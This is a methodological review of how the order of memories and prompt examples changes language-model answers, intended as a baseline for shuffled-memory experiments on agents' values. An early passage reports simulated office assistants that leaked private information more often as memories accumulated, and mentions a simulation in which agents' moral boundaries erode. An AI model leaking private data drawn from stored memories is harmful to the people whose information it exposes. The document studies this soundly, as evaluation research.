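# Order sensitivity of language models as a baseline for shuffled-memory experiments

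## What a shuffled-memory experiment tests, and why its baseline is not zero

A shuffled-memory experiment tests whether the order of an AI agent's experiences affects its values or behaviour. The agent combines a language model (a program that continues a text piece by piece) with software that stores records of its earlier interactions as memories. One copy of the agent gets its memories in the original order, and a second copy, the shuffled-memory condition, gets the same memories in a different order. The experimenter then asks both copies the same questions and compares their answers.

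Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, ran such an experiment on simulated office assistants. They replayed a long stream of office messages to each assistant, stopping after every 200 to give it the same 40 requests. They counted the replies in which stored material led the assistant to leak private information or commit a similar breach. They then repeated this with the stream shuffled, once in blocks of 50 messages and once message by message. In several of the eight memory designs, breaches still increased as memories accumulated, whatever the order. Shuffling message by message substantially cut the breach rate in MemTree, a design that stores its records in a tree. The team concluded that accumulated content is the main cause of the increase, and that how much order matters depends on the memory design.

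The MemTree result is hard to interpret because the replies could have changed for three reasons. Shuffling the messages may have led the software to build a different tree, so that the assistant really had a different memory. The language model may also have answered differently only because the same records appeared in different places in its input. Finally, some replies might have differed even between two runs of the original order.

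### Memories, probes and kinds of effect

A language model answers from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Answering does not change the model itself, so anything an agent remembers from last week has to be in that text. Between uses, the agent's records are kept in a memory store, a file or database from which software copies some or all of them into the prompt, the text the model receives. The model can then pick up a task, a fact or an attitude from the prompt without retraining, which researchers call in-context learning.

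A value probe is a fixed question or task that the experimenter scores for what the answer shows about the model's values. The experimenter gives it at set points and never writes it to memory, so that the measurement doesn't become another experience. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026), for example, the experimenters froze each agent's state and repeated a personality questionnaire with no new interactions in between. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also kept their 40 requests out of memory, though they scored safety breaches rather than stated values. Drift is a change in probe results over an agent's history.

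Suppose an office agent holds four memories:

- A: a client thanked it for owning up to a mistake.
- B: a manager complained that it worked too slowly.
- C: a colleague lied to it about a deadline.
- D: it found an error in an invoice and reported it.

The probe question is how important it is, from 1 to 5, to tell a client about an error that nobody has noticed. The four memories can be arranged in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Each memory comes last in six of them, and A comes before B in twelve.

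If the score falls when the experimenter replaces D with a note about the weather, that is a content effect, a change caused by which memories are present. Content effects can be large. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories full of personal preferences, such as impatience or thrift, before tasks where those preferences did not apply. The models degraded the settings of their software tools at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, against 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. Shuffling is meant to hold content constant, and it does when all four memories are in the prompt, but if the store passes on only the latest two records, a shuffle changes which two the model receives.

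An order effect is any change that comes from reordering the same items. Part of it may be a position effect, which depends on where an item stands in the prompt when the probe arrives. For example, D may count for more just before the question than at the top of the page. The other part is path dependence, which comes from the order in which the agent experienced the events. If the agent writes a short reflection after each event and the colleague's lie comes first, the later reflections may be more suspicious, and they stay suspicious even if the experimenter arranges the test prompt the same way in both arms. *MicroVerse* (2026), a simulation in which agents revise their own identity documents, frames a path-dependence hypothesis that a sudden shock removes moral boundaries that survive a gradual rise in pressure.

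A shuffled-memory experiment involves two kinds of order. Arrival order is the order in which records reach the agent or its memory system, and display order is the order in which the software writes them into the prompt at test time. If a store keeps every record word for word, adds nothing of its own and always displays the records in the same layout, whatever order they arrived in, then both arms of the experiment give the model identical prompts and path dependence is impossible.

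### The ideal learner that ignores order

It is tempting to assume that shuffling should change nothing unless the sequence means something. For one kind of learner that is exactly right. Items are exchangeable when their order carries no information, which for prediction means that

p(y | x₁, …, xₙ) = p(y | x_σ(1), …, x_σ(n)) for every permutation σ.

Here the x's are the observations, y is the answer or the next observation, and σ is any reshuffling of the numbers 1 to n.

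A Bayesian learner, one that starts from a prior belief and updates it by the rules of probability, satisfies this equation whenever the observations are independent given some hidden fact θ. Its belief about θ after n observations is proportional to

p(θ) × p(x₁ | θ) × p(x₂ | θ) × … × p(xₙ | θ),

and a product does not depend on the order of its factors. The converse also holds. As Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, explain, de Finetti's theorem says that any infinitely exchangeable sequence behaves as if some hidden θ had generated its items independently. They add that exchangeability belongs to whole documents and not to the tokens inside them. For an agent the unit is the complete memory, since scrambling the words within one would destroy it.

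For example, if every bias of a coin is equally likely beforehand, the ideal probability that the next flip is heads is (1 + heads) / (2 + flips). *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) scores language models against this formula. After three heads and one tail, the probability is 4/6, or 0.67, wherever the tail fell, but the intermediate estimates depend on the order. If the tail comes last, the estimate goes from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.75, 0.80 and then 0.67. If the tail comes first, it goes from 0.50 to 0.33, 0.50, 0.60 and then 0.67. So even an ideal agent would give different answers to probes halfway through a shuffled history, because by then it would have received different items. The prediction of zero change applies only once both arms hold the same set of items.

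Language models follow this rule loosely. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that small open models broadly update as the formula requires but discount older flips. To measure this discounting, the researchers fitted a factor γ that multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence at each new flip. At γ = 1, order has no effect; the fitted values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. The table applies the discounted rule to the four possible orders of three heads and one tail, starting from an even prior.

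| Order of flips | Ideal learner (γ = 1) | γ = 0.88, as fitted to Llama-3.1-8B | γ = 0.47, as fitted to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| H H H T | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| H H T H | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| H T H H | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| T H H H | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

These figures are calculated from the fitted rule, not measured, and they probably overstate the forgetting. Gupta and colleagues fitted γ on sequences in which the coin's bias switched halfway, where it makes sense to give recent flips more weight. Still, any γ below 1 makes order matter even when the order carries no information.

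Real memories are often not exchangeable. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) proves that the ideal predictor ignores the order of its context, but notes that this result may fail when the learner chooses its own inputs or the source of the data changes along the way. Both conditions are common for agents. What an agent does on Monday affects what happens to it on Tuesday, and a manager's new instruction replaces the old one. An ideal learner given such memories undated and out of order could reasonably answer differently, so the prediction of zero effect covers only memories whose order is uninformative. Whether an experiment meets that condition depends on the choice of shuffle.

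### Why language models depend on order

The shortfall starts in the architecture. A transformer, the design behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for each, called its representation. It does this through attention, which mixes in information from other tokens. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) shows that, without restrictions on attention, reordering the tokens reorders their representations in the same way but does not otherwise change them. Models that generate text instead use causal attention, in which a mask blocks information from later tokens. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) states formally that what the model computes at one position therefore cannot depend on later positions.

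If memory A, the grateful client, comes first, the model computes A's representation without any information from the other three memories, whereas if A comes last, the model also uses B, C and D. The probe follows all four memories in both cases and can draw on all of them, but the representations of those memories differ between the two orders.

In *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024) moved one example through the slots of a ten-example prompt and compared the representations of one of its tokens. The similarity between slots fell as low as 0.553 in Llama-2-chat-7B, a causal model, but typically stayed above 0.90 in Flan-T5-XL, which lets all input tokens attend to each other. The causal models' answers also depended more on order. Among exam questions that a majority vote over 20 orders got right,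 the four causal models got 18 to 25% wrong in at least one order, compared with 10 to 11% for the three models with full attention. The two groups also differ in training, so the comparison doesn't show that the causal mask is responsible for the gap.

Models also carry explicit position signals. The common rotary scheme makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, but *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) traces how absolute position still enters, partly through the causal mask. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports that the mask also creates a preference for early positions, even in models with no position signal.

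Amit (2026), in *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention*, separated these channels by training variants of Gemma 3 1B to pick an action from a list. With ordinary causal attention, reordering the list changed 8.3% of choices. Blocking attention between the listed actions cut this to 3.8%, and also restarting the position count at each action cut it to 0.1%. Restarting the count without blocking attention raised it to 12.2%. In this model, attention between items was the larger cause of order sensitivity, and position signals accounted for the rest. The evidence comes from one training run per variant and from lists of actions, not memories. Blocking attention between items would also be of little use to an agent, because its memories often make sense only in relation to one another.

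### How far real models are from the ideal

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested models of the Llama-2 to GPT-4 generation for the martingale property, a consequence of exchangeability. Given the same data, a learner's prediction for the next observation should equal its prediction for any later one. The study gave a model 50 coin flips, let it generate more, and looked for a trend in the generated flips. A drift toward heads, for example, would mean that the model's predictions had changed without any new evidence.

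Over 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range of a reference Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, models left that range more often. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated on numbers from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 clearly deviated on short texts about symptoms and disease. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between short and long runs may be partly due to errors accumulating. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100.

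Exchangeable predictions always have the martingale property, so a model that fails the test does not make exchangeable predictions, though a model that passes might not either. Falck and colleagues established that the predictions were not exchangeable, but they did not reorder any prompts in these tests, so they did not measure how much shuffling affects the predictions.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that finding and ask about the cost. They measure how much worse a model predicts than the ideal learner, and show that for exchangeable data the average shortfall splits exactly in two:

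average shortfall of a single order = shortfall of the order-averaged prediction + J, with J ≥ 0.

J is the part of the shortfall that comes from using one arbitrary order. If the ideal answer is 0.67 and two orders give 0.57 and 0.77, the averaged prediction is perfect and the whole shortfall is J. Their title means that the model may be close to Bayesian when its predictions are averaged over orders, even though the prediction from any one order is off.

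With 256 coin flips in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell short of the ideal by only 0.020 bits per prediction, and the 14-billion-parameter version by 0.011 bits. These figures were calculated after mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into the predictions to avoid extreme probabilities. On 1,200 exam questions with eight worked examples each, the probability of the correct answer had a standard deviation of about 0.016 across random orders of the examples, which was usually too little to change the top choice.

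That is reassuring for prediction, but less so for value probes. Chlon and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much answers can differ between orders for a given shortfall. At 0.020 bits, the bound allows a root-mean-square difference of 17 percentage points in the probability of heads between two random orders. The actual difference may be far smaller, but a low prediction loss does not rule out a shift that would look like a change of attitude.

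Chlon and colleagues blame positional encoding for the order effects. When they restarted the position count at each example in Qwen2.5-7B, the variance between orders fell about 21-fold on coin flips. This is hard to reconcile with Amit's result, where the same step alone did harm. Chlon and colleagues also trained small models from scratch, but the output stage of those models ignores order by design once position signals are removed, so the experiment cannot rule out the causal mask as a cause. Restarting the count also badly hurt performance on a task in which the first example carried special meaning. The mechanisms that produce meaningless order effects also let a model use order when it matters, and Chlon and colleagues warn against averaging over orders where chronology is part of the task.

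Training can make a causal model nearly insensitive to order, at least on a narrow statistical task. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a causal model trained specifically for Bayesian prediction. Its predictions barely changed across ten reorderings of the same context, although its design doesn't guarantee this.

### The null hypothesis

An experimenter who expects zero change will therefore find an "effect of experience" in almost any agent. A first correction is to run exactly the same prompt again and measure how often the answers differ, which is called the noise floor. Order excess is the disagreement between orders minus the disagreement between repeated runs of one order. The flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changes at least once over a stated number of runs or orders.

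Subtracting the noise floor is not enough. In the personality experiment described above, one comparison condition with an unchanged prompt returned the same score every time once the experimenters set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most likely next token. But shuffling changes the prompt, so it can change the answer even at temperature zero.

Suppose that 14 of 100 probe answers differ between the original order and a shuffled one, and that 5 differ between two runs of the original order. The order excess is then 9 points. If two random shuffles of the same memories differ from each other in 13 answers, their order excess is 8 points, so only 1 of the 9 points could be due to anything special about the original order.

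The null hypothesis for a shuffled-memory experiment is thus that the original order differs from the shuffles no more than meaningless reorderings differ from each other, in the same model with the same probes. A figure from another model can't serve as the baseline, because order sensitivity can vary widely between models. When Chlon and colleagues shuffled the evidence passages in factual questions, the extra loss from using a single order was 0.104 nats (a unit of prediction loss) per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B, a tenfold difference even though the models are nearly the same size.

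## Choosing what to shuffle

Shuffling an agent's memories can mean four different things, because several steps lie between the agent's experiences and its answer to a value probe. In outline:

rₜ = W(taskₜ, Mₜ₋₁)  the agent does its t-th task, using its memory so far, and writes a record

Mₜ = B(Mₜ₋₁, rₜ)  the memory software adds the record to the store

P = L(M_T, probe)  the software lays out the prompt from the final store

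The language model then answers P. Each kind of shuffle reruns some of these steps and leaves the others alone.

A display shuffle changes only L. The experimenter leaves the store unchanged and writes the same records into the prompt in a different order. This measures position effects without requiring anyone to run the agent again. It cannot measure path dependence, because both arms start from the same store M_T. If an early lie made some notes more suspicious, those notes appear in both prompts, so their effect on the answer cancels out in the comparison.

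An arrival shuffle feeds the finished records to an empty store in a new order. Step B runs again, so the software may merge, summarise or drop different records. The design's weakness is that step W does not run again. For example, an agent may have found an error in an invoice only because a colleague had just lied to it and it had started checking everything. If the experimenter moves the lie to the end, the record of the invoice error stays in the history, although without the earlier lie the agent might never have checked the invoice. An arrival shuffle therefore does not test how an agent's earlier choices shape its later records, so path dependence may still exist even if the shuffle makes no difference.

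In a task shuffle, the agent starts with an empty store, repeats its tasks in a new order and writes new records. This is the only one of the four designs that includes the agent's own behavior, but the two arms no longer hold the same memories, so the experimenter has shuffled experiences rather than memories. Two runs in the same order would also produce somewhat different records, so each order needs several runs. Some tasks can't be reordered; for example, an agent can't correct an invoice before it arrives.

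A date shuffle keeps the text of every record the same and reassigns the dates among the records. The agent is then told that the same events happened at different times.

### Reversing the arrival of fixed records

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) carried out an arrival shuffle in *RoutePrism* and traced its effects stage by stage. They used simulated conversations from PersonaMem, a benchmark for personal assistants, in which each user has four to seven session records. For each question they built the memory twice, once with the records in their listed order and once in reverse. They kept the text and dates of the records, the memory rules, the question and the answering model the same. The main comparison covers 63 multiple-choice fact-recall questions about 29 users.

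Two of the memory policies discard records. A compacting policy groups records that share enough words and keeps only the last one to arrive in each group. A simpler policy keeps the last three records to arrive. In the main comparison, both policies displayed the surviving records in one fixed order, so display order could not explain a difference.

In one example, a user has four records, and the question is about the user's experience of budgeting. The compacting policy puts all four records in one group. In the listed order, it keeps only the last record, about later financial activities, so the assistant loses the evidence it needs. If the order is reversed, the policy keeps the record listed first, about the joy of making a budget with friends, which supports the correct answer.

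Xu and colleagues measured how far the two builds gave the model the same records:

overlap = number of records in both prompts / number of records in either prompt

The overlap averaged 0.057 for the compacting policy and 0.166 for the policy that keeps three records. The second figure is mostly arithmetic. If a policy keeps the latest k of n records, with k smaller than n, reversal gives an overlap of

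max(0, 2k − n) / min(n, 2k).

With k = 3, the overlap is 0.5 for a user with four records, 0.2 for five, and zero for six or seven. The formula also fits a second test on histories of 38 to 62 sessions, where windows of 8 and 16 sessions had no overlap between the two orders and a window of 32 had an average overlap of 0.349. An experimenter can calculate the overlap before running anything. If it is low, the two arms differ in content regardless of how the language model behaves.

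The answers changed as well. The two builds disagreed by 53 percentage points under the compacting policy and 49 under the three-record policy, after subtracting the disagreement between repeated answers to one prompt. Reversal raised accuracy by 44 points under the compacting policy but by only 3 under the three-record policy (95% interval −18 to +24), where it corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. A value experiment that compared only average scores would have missed the changes under the three-record policy.

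The large gain from reversal is also weak evidence about shuffling in general. The records that support the correct answers tend to come early in these histories, at a median of a quarter of the way through, and a rule that keeps the last arrival discards them. The compacting policy kept a supporting record for about 12% of questions in the listed order, 64% in reverse order, and 32% on average across all possible orders. Swapping the first and second halves of the history changed 35% of answers but moved accuracy by only one point. Reversal is a single, rather extreme permutation, so several random orders would give a more representative estimate of the effect of shuffling.

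The compacting policy depends on order when it forms groups and when it chooses which record in each group survives. Xu and colleagues let arrival order affect one step at a time. Under reversal, the choice of survivor alone changed the records that reached the model for all 63 questions, while grouping alone changed them for 4. Under the half-swap, the counts were 63 and 2. If both steps process the records in a fixed order, such as by identifier, arrival order has no effect on which records survive. This is a simple way to remove this kind of order effect from an agent when the effect is not being studied.

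### Whether the lost record mattered

A different set of records need not produce a different answer, since two records may state the same fact. To find out whether a lost record mattered, Xu and colleagues compared four prompts for the same question:

- Support present: the prompt includes the record that supports the correct answer.
- Support absent: the other build order has displaced that record.
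- Restored: the experimenters put the displaced record back.
- Replaced: they put in a different record from the same user, which does not support the answer.

All four prompts contain the same number of records, in the same fixed order and with the same total length. The table gives the accuracies.

| Policy | Questions | Present | Absent | Restored | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compacting | 33 | 0.875 | 0.210 | 0.881 | 0.280 |
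| Three most recent | 36 | 0.940 | 0.269 | 0.917 | 0.167 |

Restoring one record recovered more than 60 percentage points under either policy, while putting an unhelpful record in the same place recovered little or nothing. Under the compacting policy, the close match between "present" and "restored" is weaker evidence than it looks, because 62 of the 66 pairs of prompts were word for word the same. Comparing "restored" with "replaced" is more informative.

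The size of the gain depends on the answering model. Under the compacting policy, restoration added 67 to 81 points for four proprietary models, but only 21 for the small open model Qwen3-8B. On 24 questions about the longer histories, one of the proprietary models scored 100% with the record, 0% without it, 100% after restoration and 4% after replacement.

Lost records also played a role across the full set of 589 questions. When the policy passed every record to the model, 15% of answers differed between the two orders, compared with 51% with compaction. The 15% is not far above the 12% that differed between runs of unchanged prompts in a separate sample.

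The same test would work for value probes, with the score in the original arm taking the place of a correct answer. The office agent has four memories: the grateful client (A), the impatient manager (B), the lying colleague (C) and the invoice error (D). If the store keeps the latest two records, the order A, B, C, D leaves C and D, and the reverse order leaves B and A. If the agent rates telling a client about an error as less important in the reversed arm, the experimenter can replace B with D in one prompt and with a neutral note of the same length in another. If D brings the score back up and the neutral note does not, the loss of D explains the difference.

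This would count as path dependence, since it survives a controlled layout. But it would be a simple kind, in which the order of events determined what the agent forgot. It would give no reason to think the agent had formed a different attitude toward the same facts.

### Memories that summarise or annotate

Many memory systems rewrite their records instead of discarding them, so a list of surviving records reveals little about what changed. Xu and colleagues tested a MemoChat-style system, which sorts past conversations by topic and stores short summaries. Reversing the arrival order changed the prompt for all 63 questions, but it changed which source records the prompt drew on for only one.

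The effect on answers was small. With seven answers per prompt, disagreement exceeded run-to-run noise by about 4 points. This excess disappeared when the researchers reused each finished memory for other questions about the same users. When they varied the build and the layout separately, the build mattered more.

A-MEM stores linked notes and uses a language model to revise the tags and descriptions of older notes as new ones arrive. Across 29 histories, 152 of 154 sets of tags and 144 of 154 descriptions differed between the two orders, while the links and main text of the notes stayed the same. The software passes only the main text to the answering model, so each of the 63 questions had the same prompt in both orders. About 10% of the answers still differed, which can only be noise. The tag changes may not be due to order either, because the language model might have written different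 tags on a second run in the same order.

An experimenter who runs an arrival shuffle should therefore save the records that reach the prompt, the full text of the prompt and the contents of the store. If only the store differs, the difference is hidden but could matter once the software displays more of its notes.

### Screening out order that carries meaning

The prediction of zero effect applies only to memories whose order carries no information. The order of the longer histories does carry information, and reversing them with a window of eight sessions lowered accuracy by 13 points overall and by 39 points on questions about facts that had changed during the conversation. The correct answers to those questions were usually in the later sessions, which the reversed build discarded.

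Xu and colleagues screened their questions for this problem. They started with 146 fact-recall questions, leaving out those about changing preferences and those asking for recommendations. Two "annotators" read each question with its answer options and the user's complete set of records, without knowing the correct answer or the results of either build. They accepted a question if no reordering of the records could change the intended answer, and rejected it if the answer depended on sequence, recency or an update. The main set consists of the 63 questions that both accepted.

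The annotators were two separate readings by one AI model. They gave the same label to 116 of the 146 questions, or 79.45%. From how often each reading used each label, chance alone would give 43.92%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is then

κ = (0.7945 − 0.4392) / (1 − 0.4392) ≈ 0.634.

That is moderate agreement at best, and in a third reading under the same instructions, the same model accepted only 25 questions. The disagreements were often about small points. In one question, "anymore" could signal a change of preference or simply be part of recalling an event. In another, a user had given up competitive cooking classes, and the readings differed on whether this changed the user's interest in recipes.

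The main result does not depend much on the screen. On the 24 questions that passed all three readings, the excess disagreement between orders was 43 points, compared with 46 on the original 63 in the same analysis. Results in other experiments may depend more on the screen, so it makes sense to repeat the analysis on a stricter subset.

Facts that replace earlier facts are the most obvious thing to screen for. The test conversations in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) include new values, lapsed exceptions, withdrawn decisions and values derived from other values. If a project needs five external annotators because of how many internal ones it has, a change in the internal number makes the five out of date, even though no later message mentions external annotators. A screen that looks only for direct contradictions would pass the record of the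 five and the record of the change as independent.

Models handle such updates badly even in the original order. Fan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 questions with all the necessary evidence in the prompt, and it got 36 wrong. AI judges attributed 16 of these errors to acting on old or incomplete facts, though human annotators found this cause less often. On the team's own benchmark, the strongest existing method with the same model gave the current value only 20.5% of the time. A method that explicitly marks superseded facts reached 36.3%.

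Conflicting instructions make the results of a shuffled-memory experiment ambiguous. If a manager first asks for speed and later asks for care, an agent in the shuffled arm that favours speed may have correctly followed the latest instruction in its new history, or it may have made an error that the same model also makes in the original order. Both cases look the same in the final score, so it is better to remove such pairs of instructions before shuffling.

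A memory system also should not always accept the later of two conflicting statements. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) uses 56 short histories in which a fact is followed by a valid correction, a rumour or some other challenge. A good memory system should accept the correction, ignore the rumour and be more resistant to change when earlier events have confirmed the fact several times. Six systems answered between 41.5% and 88.4% of the questions correctly, and systems with similar totals differed in how they updated. If a shuffle moves a correction ahead of the mistake it corrects, the result will partly reflect how the memory system handles updates.

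Memories linked by cause and effect need the same care. If the client thanked the agent for admitting a mistake (A), and that mistake was the invoice error (D), then D has to come before A. The experimenter can drop one of the two memories, or use only the orders with D before A, which leaves 12 of the 24. Joining D and A into one block leaves 6. Words such as "again", "still" and "as I said yesterday" are signs that one record may depend on another.

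Value probes have no correct answer, so they need a slightly different screening question. One could ask whether a sensible person who lived through the events in the other order would have good reason to answer differently. At least two readers should apply this question to the complete set of memories before anyone sees the results. If they screened only the records that reach the prompt, the choice of memories would depend on the memory system under test.

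### Position and dates as signs of time

Even when records pass the screen, a model can read a false chronology into their layout. Given a list of undated memories, it may assume that the first is the oldest and the last is the most recent.

*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) showed that models can judge order from position alone. Pink, Vo and colleagues gave two Llama 3.1 models a full detective novel without its dates and chapter numbers, followed by two 50-word passages, and asked which had come first. Accuracy was close to chance for neighbouring passages and reached 70% or more for distant ones. They then shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, which largely destroyed the plot, and asked about the order in the shuffled text. Accuracy did not change significantly. They traced the ability to a signal of text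 position, which a single attention unit recovers when the passage appears again.

This test shows that information about order is available to the models, but because they were told to judge order, it doesn't show that they treat position as time when answering a question about values. In a display shuffle of undated memories, a model asked how its view of clients has developed could give a coherent account of a development that never took place.

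If the shuffled records keep their true dates, the model can use them to recover the real sequence, though the dates conflict with the positions. If the experimenter rewrites the dates to match the new positions, the model receives a consistent but different history, and a changed answer may be reasonable. If the experimenter removes the dates, position is the main clue to the sequence. These are three different experiments, and experimenters reporting a display shuffle should specify which one they ran.

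Moving dates among records can make the stored answers wrong, so anyone who shuffles dates has to work out the expected answers again. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *MEMARENA*, reassigned the dates of conversations 500 times in a simulated world of 50 people over 15 days. They left the text alone and checked whether the stored answers to 150 questions about time still held. The correct order relation survived in 49.6%, 16.8% and 33.0% of cases for three types of question, almost exactly the chance rates of one half, one sixth and one third. A model scored against the old answers would still get a plausible-looking score, but the score would no longer measure its reasoning about time.

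Dates can also determine which memories the model receives. The memory system RaMem matches the dates of its records to the period a question refers to. In *RaMem*, Yang, Kan and colleagues (2026) shuffled the time fields among the memories without changing their content. On questions that activated the date matching, the share with the right memory in the top ten fell from 0.807 to 0.236 with GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.717 to 0.184 with Qwen3-8B. Over all the questions tested, it fell only from 0.755 to 0.674 with GPT-4.1-mini.

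Shuffling the dates hurt the answers less than the retrieval. On the same date-sensitive questions, GPT-4.1-mini's score for word overlap with the reference answer fell from 0.60 to 0.50. Still, in a system of this kind, a date shuffle changes the content of the prompt, so the two arms do not hold the same memories at test time. A date shuffle is most useful as a check on whether the software or the model uses dates at all.

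The table summarises the four designs, assuming that the memories have passed the screen and that the difference exceeds run-to-run noise.

| What the experimenter shuffles | What stays fixed | What a difference would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Display order | Records and store | A position effect, which may include treating position as time; no evidence of path dependence |
| Arrival order | Text and dates of the records | If the layout is also fixed, path dependence through what the memory software kept or rewrote |
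| Task order | The tasks and the empty starting store | The total effect of order, including the agent's conduct and the new content of its records |
| Dates | Text of the records | The software or the model uses dates; no evidence of path dependence |

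## How much reordering the examples in a prompt changes results

Researchers have run display shuffles with solved examples instead of memories since 2021. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples in the prompt, followed by a new case for the model to solve. A prompt about film reviews might label "Subpar acting" negative and "Beautiful film" positive, then end with "Amazing" unlabeled. The examples are independent, so an ideal learner would give the same answer whatever their order.

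### The first experiments

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four labelled film reviews on a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters. Reordering could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best results of the time. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested the 24 orders of one set of four reviews on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others around 50%.

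Lu and colleagues found that most of the failing prompts produced answers skewed toward one label. A model that calls every review positive scores 50% if half of the reviews are positive, so a score of 50% doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost the ability to tell a good review from a bad one.

Zhao and colleagues traced the lopsided answers partly to majority-label bias, a tendency to give the most common label among the examples, and recency bias, a tendency to repeat labels from near the end of the prompt. Recency bias could outweigh majority-label bias. When three positive examples were followed by one negative one, the model called nearly 90% of reviews negative. On a fact-completion task, the model repeated the answers of the first two examples about 8 percentage points too often, and those of the third and fourth 14 and 16 points too often.

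These biases usually moved all the model's probabilities in the same direction. With one prompt, raising the cut-off for "positive" from 0.50 to 0.68 made the model 94% accurate. To correct for this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with a meaningless input such as "N/A", which the model might give, for instance, a 61.8% probability of being positive. They then rescaled the probabilities so that positive and negative were equally likely for that input. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points, but when Lu and colleagues applied it to a GPT-2 model, results still varied widely with the order of the examples.

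Recency bias could directly affect the office agent if its records include its own earlier ratings. If the last two ratings in the prompt are 2s, the model may answer 2 regardless of what the memories describe. The prompt should omit the agent's earlier ratings.

Good orders did not transfer between models. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. The rank correlation of the 24 orders between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3 was 0.05, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 175-billion version scored about 94% on film reviews with almost no variation between orders, so there was little difference to rank.

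### Reordering compared with replacing

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether reordering the examples in a prompt affects results as much as replacing them. They built ten sets of examples for each task and tested every set in ten random orders, always on the same 500 questions. They used GPT-5 nano and 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The tasks included exam questions, mathematics and sorting news by topic, with 8 to 28 examples per prompt.

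To put different sets in "the same order", they first sorted each set by a fixed rule (by label and then alphabetically, or only alphabetically for mathematics) and then applied the same rearrangement to each sorted list. If aᵢⱼ is the accuracy with set i in order j, the two measures are

order sensitivity = average over sets i of SD(aᵢ₁, …, aᵢ₁₀)

selection sensitivity = average over orders j of SD(a₁ⱼ, …, a₁₀ⱼ),

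where SD is the standard deviation. Across all models and tasks, order sensitivity averaged 0.0197 and selection sensitivity 0.0225, or about 2.0 and 2.3 percentage points. The table gives some of the models.

| Model | Order (points) | Selection (points) | Selection / order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.23 | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 | 1.42 |
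| DeepSeek Distill 1.5B | 3.62 | 3.64 | 1.01 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.34 | 1.98 | 0.85 |

Suppose an experimenter compares an agent's original memories with a shuffled version and with a different set of memories. Two random draws typically differ by √2 times their standard deviation, so with the averages above, the shuffled version would differ from the original by about 2.8 points and the different set by about 3.2. An experimenter who reported that shuffling changed the agent "almost as much as giving it a different past" would then be describing the usual effect of a meaningless reordering.

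This applies only when the replacements are of the same kind as the originals. Li and colleagues replaced random examples with other random examples of the same task, which is like replacing one client's thanks with another's. Replacing all the office agent's memories with notes about the weather would remove information and could have a much larger effect.

The two measures also overlap. An order may suit one set of examples and not another, and that mismatch adds to both. So does any random variation between runs, for which Li and colleagues report no separate estimate. If V stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation, then

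order sensitivity² ≈ V(order) + V(remainder)

selection sensitivity² ≈ V(set) + V(remainder),

where the remainder contains the mismatch and the noise. Subtracting the averages gives V(set) − V(order) ≈ 0.0225² − 0.0197² ≈ 0.00012. If no order is better than another across all sets, V(order) is zero, and the sets themselves account for a standard deviation of only about 1.1 points. The calculation is rough, because it uses averages over very different models and tasks. Still, it shows why an experimenter should test each set of memories in several orders. With a single order per set, much of an apparent content effect may come from the arrangement.

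Accuracy also doesn't show changes that cancel out. A difference of 2.8 points on 500 questions is 14 answers. If every changed answer went from right to wrong, 14 changes, or about 3% of the questions, would produce that difference. If each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a typical net difference of 14 would require about 14² = 196 changes, or 39% of the questions. Flip rates therefore can't be calculated from the accuracy figures. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) measures them directly in 18 models.

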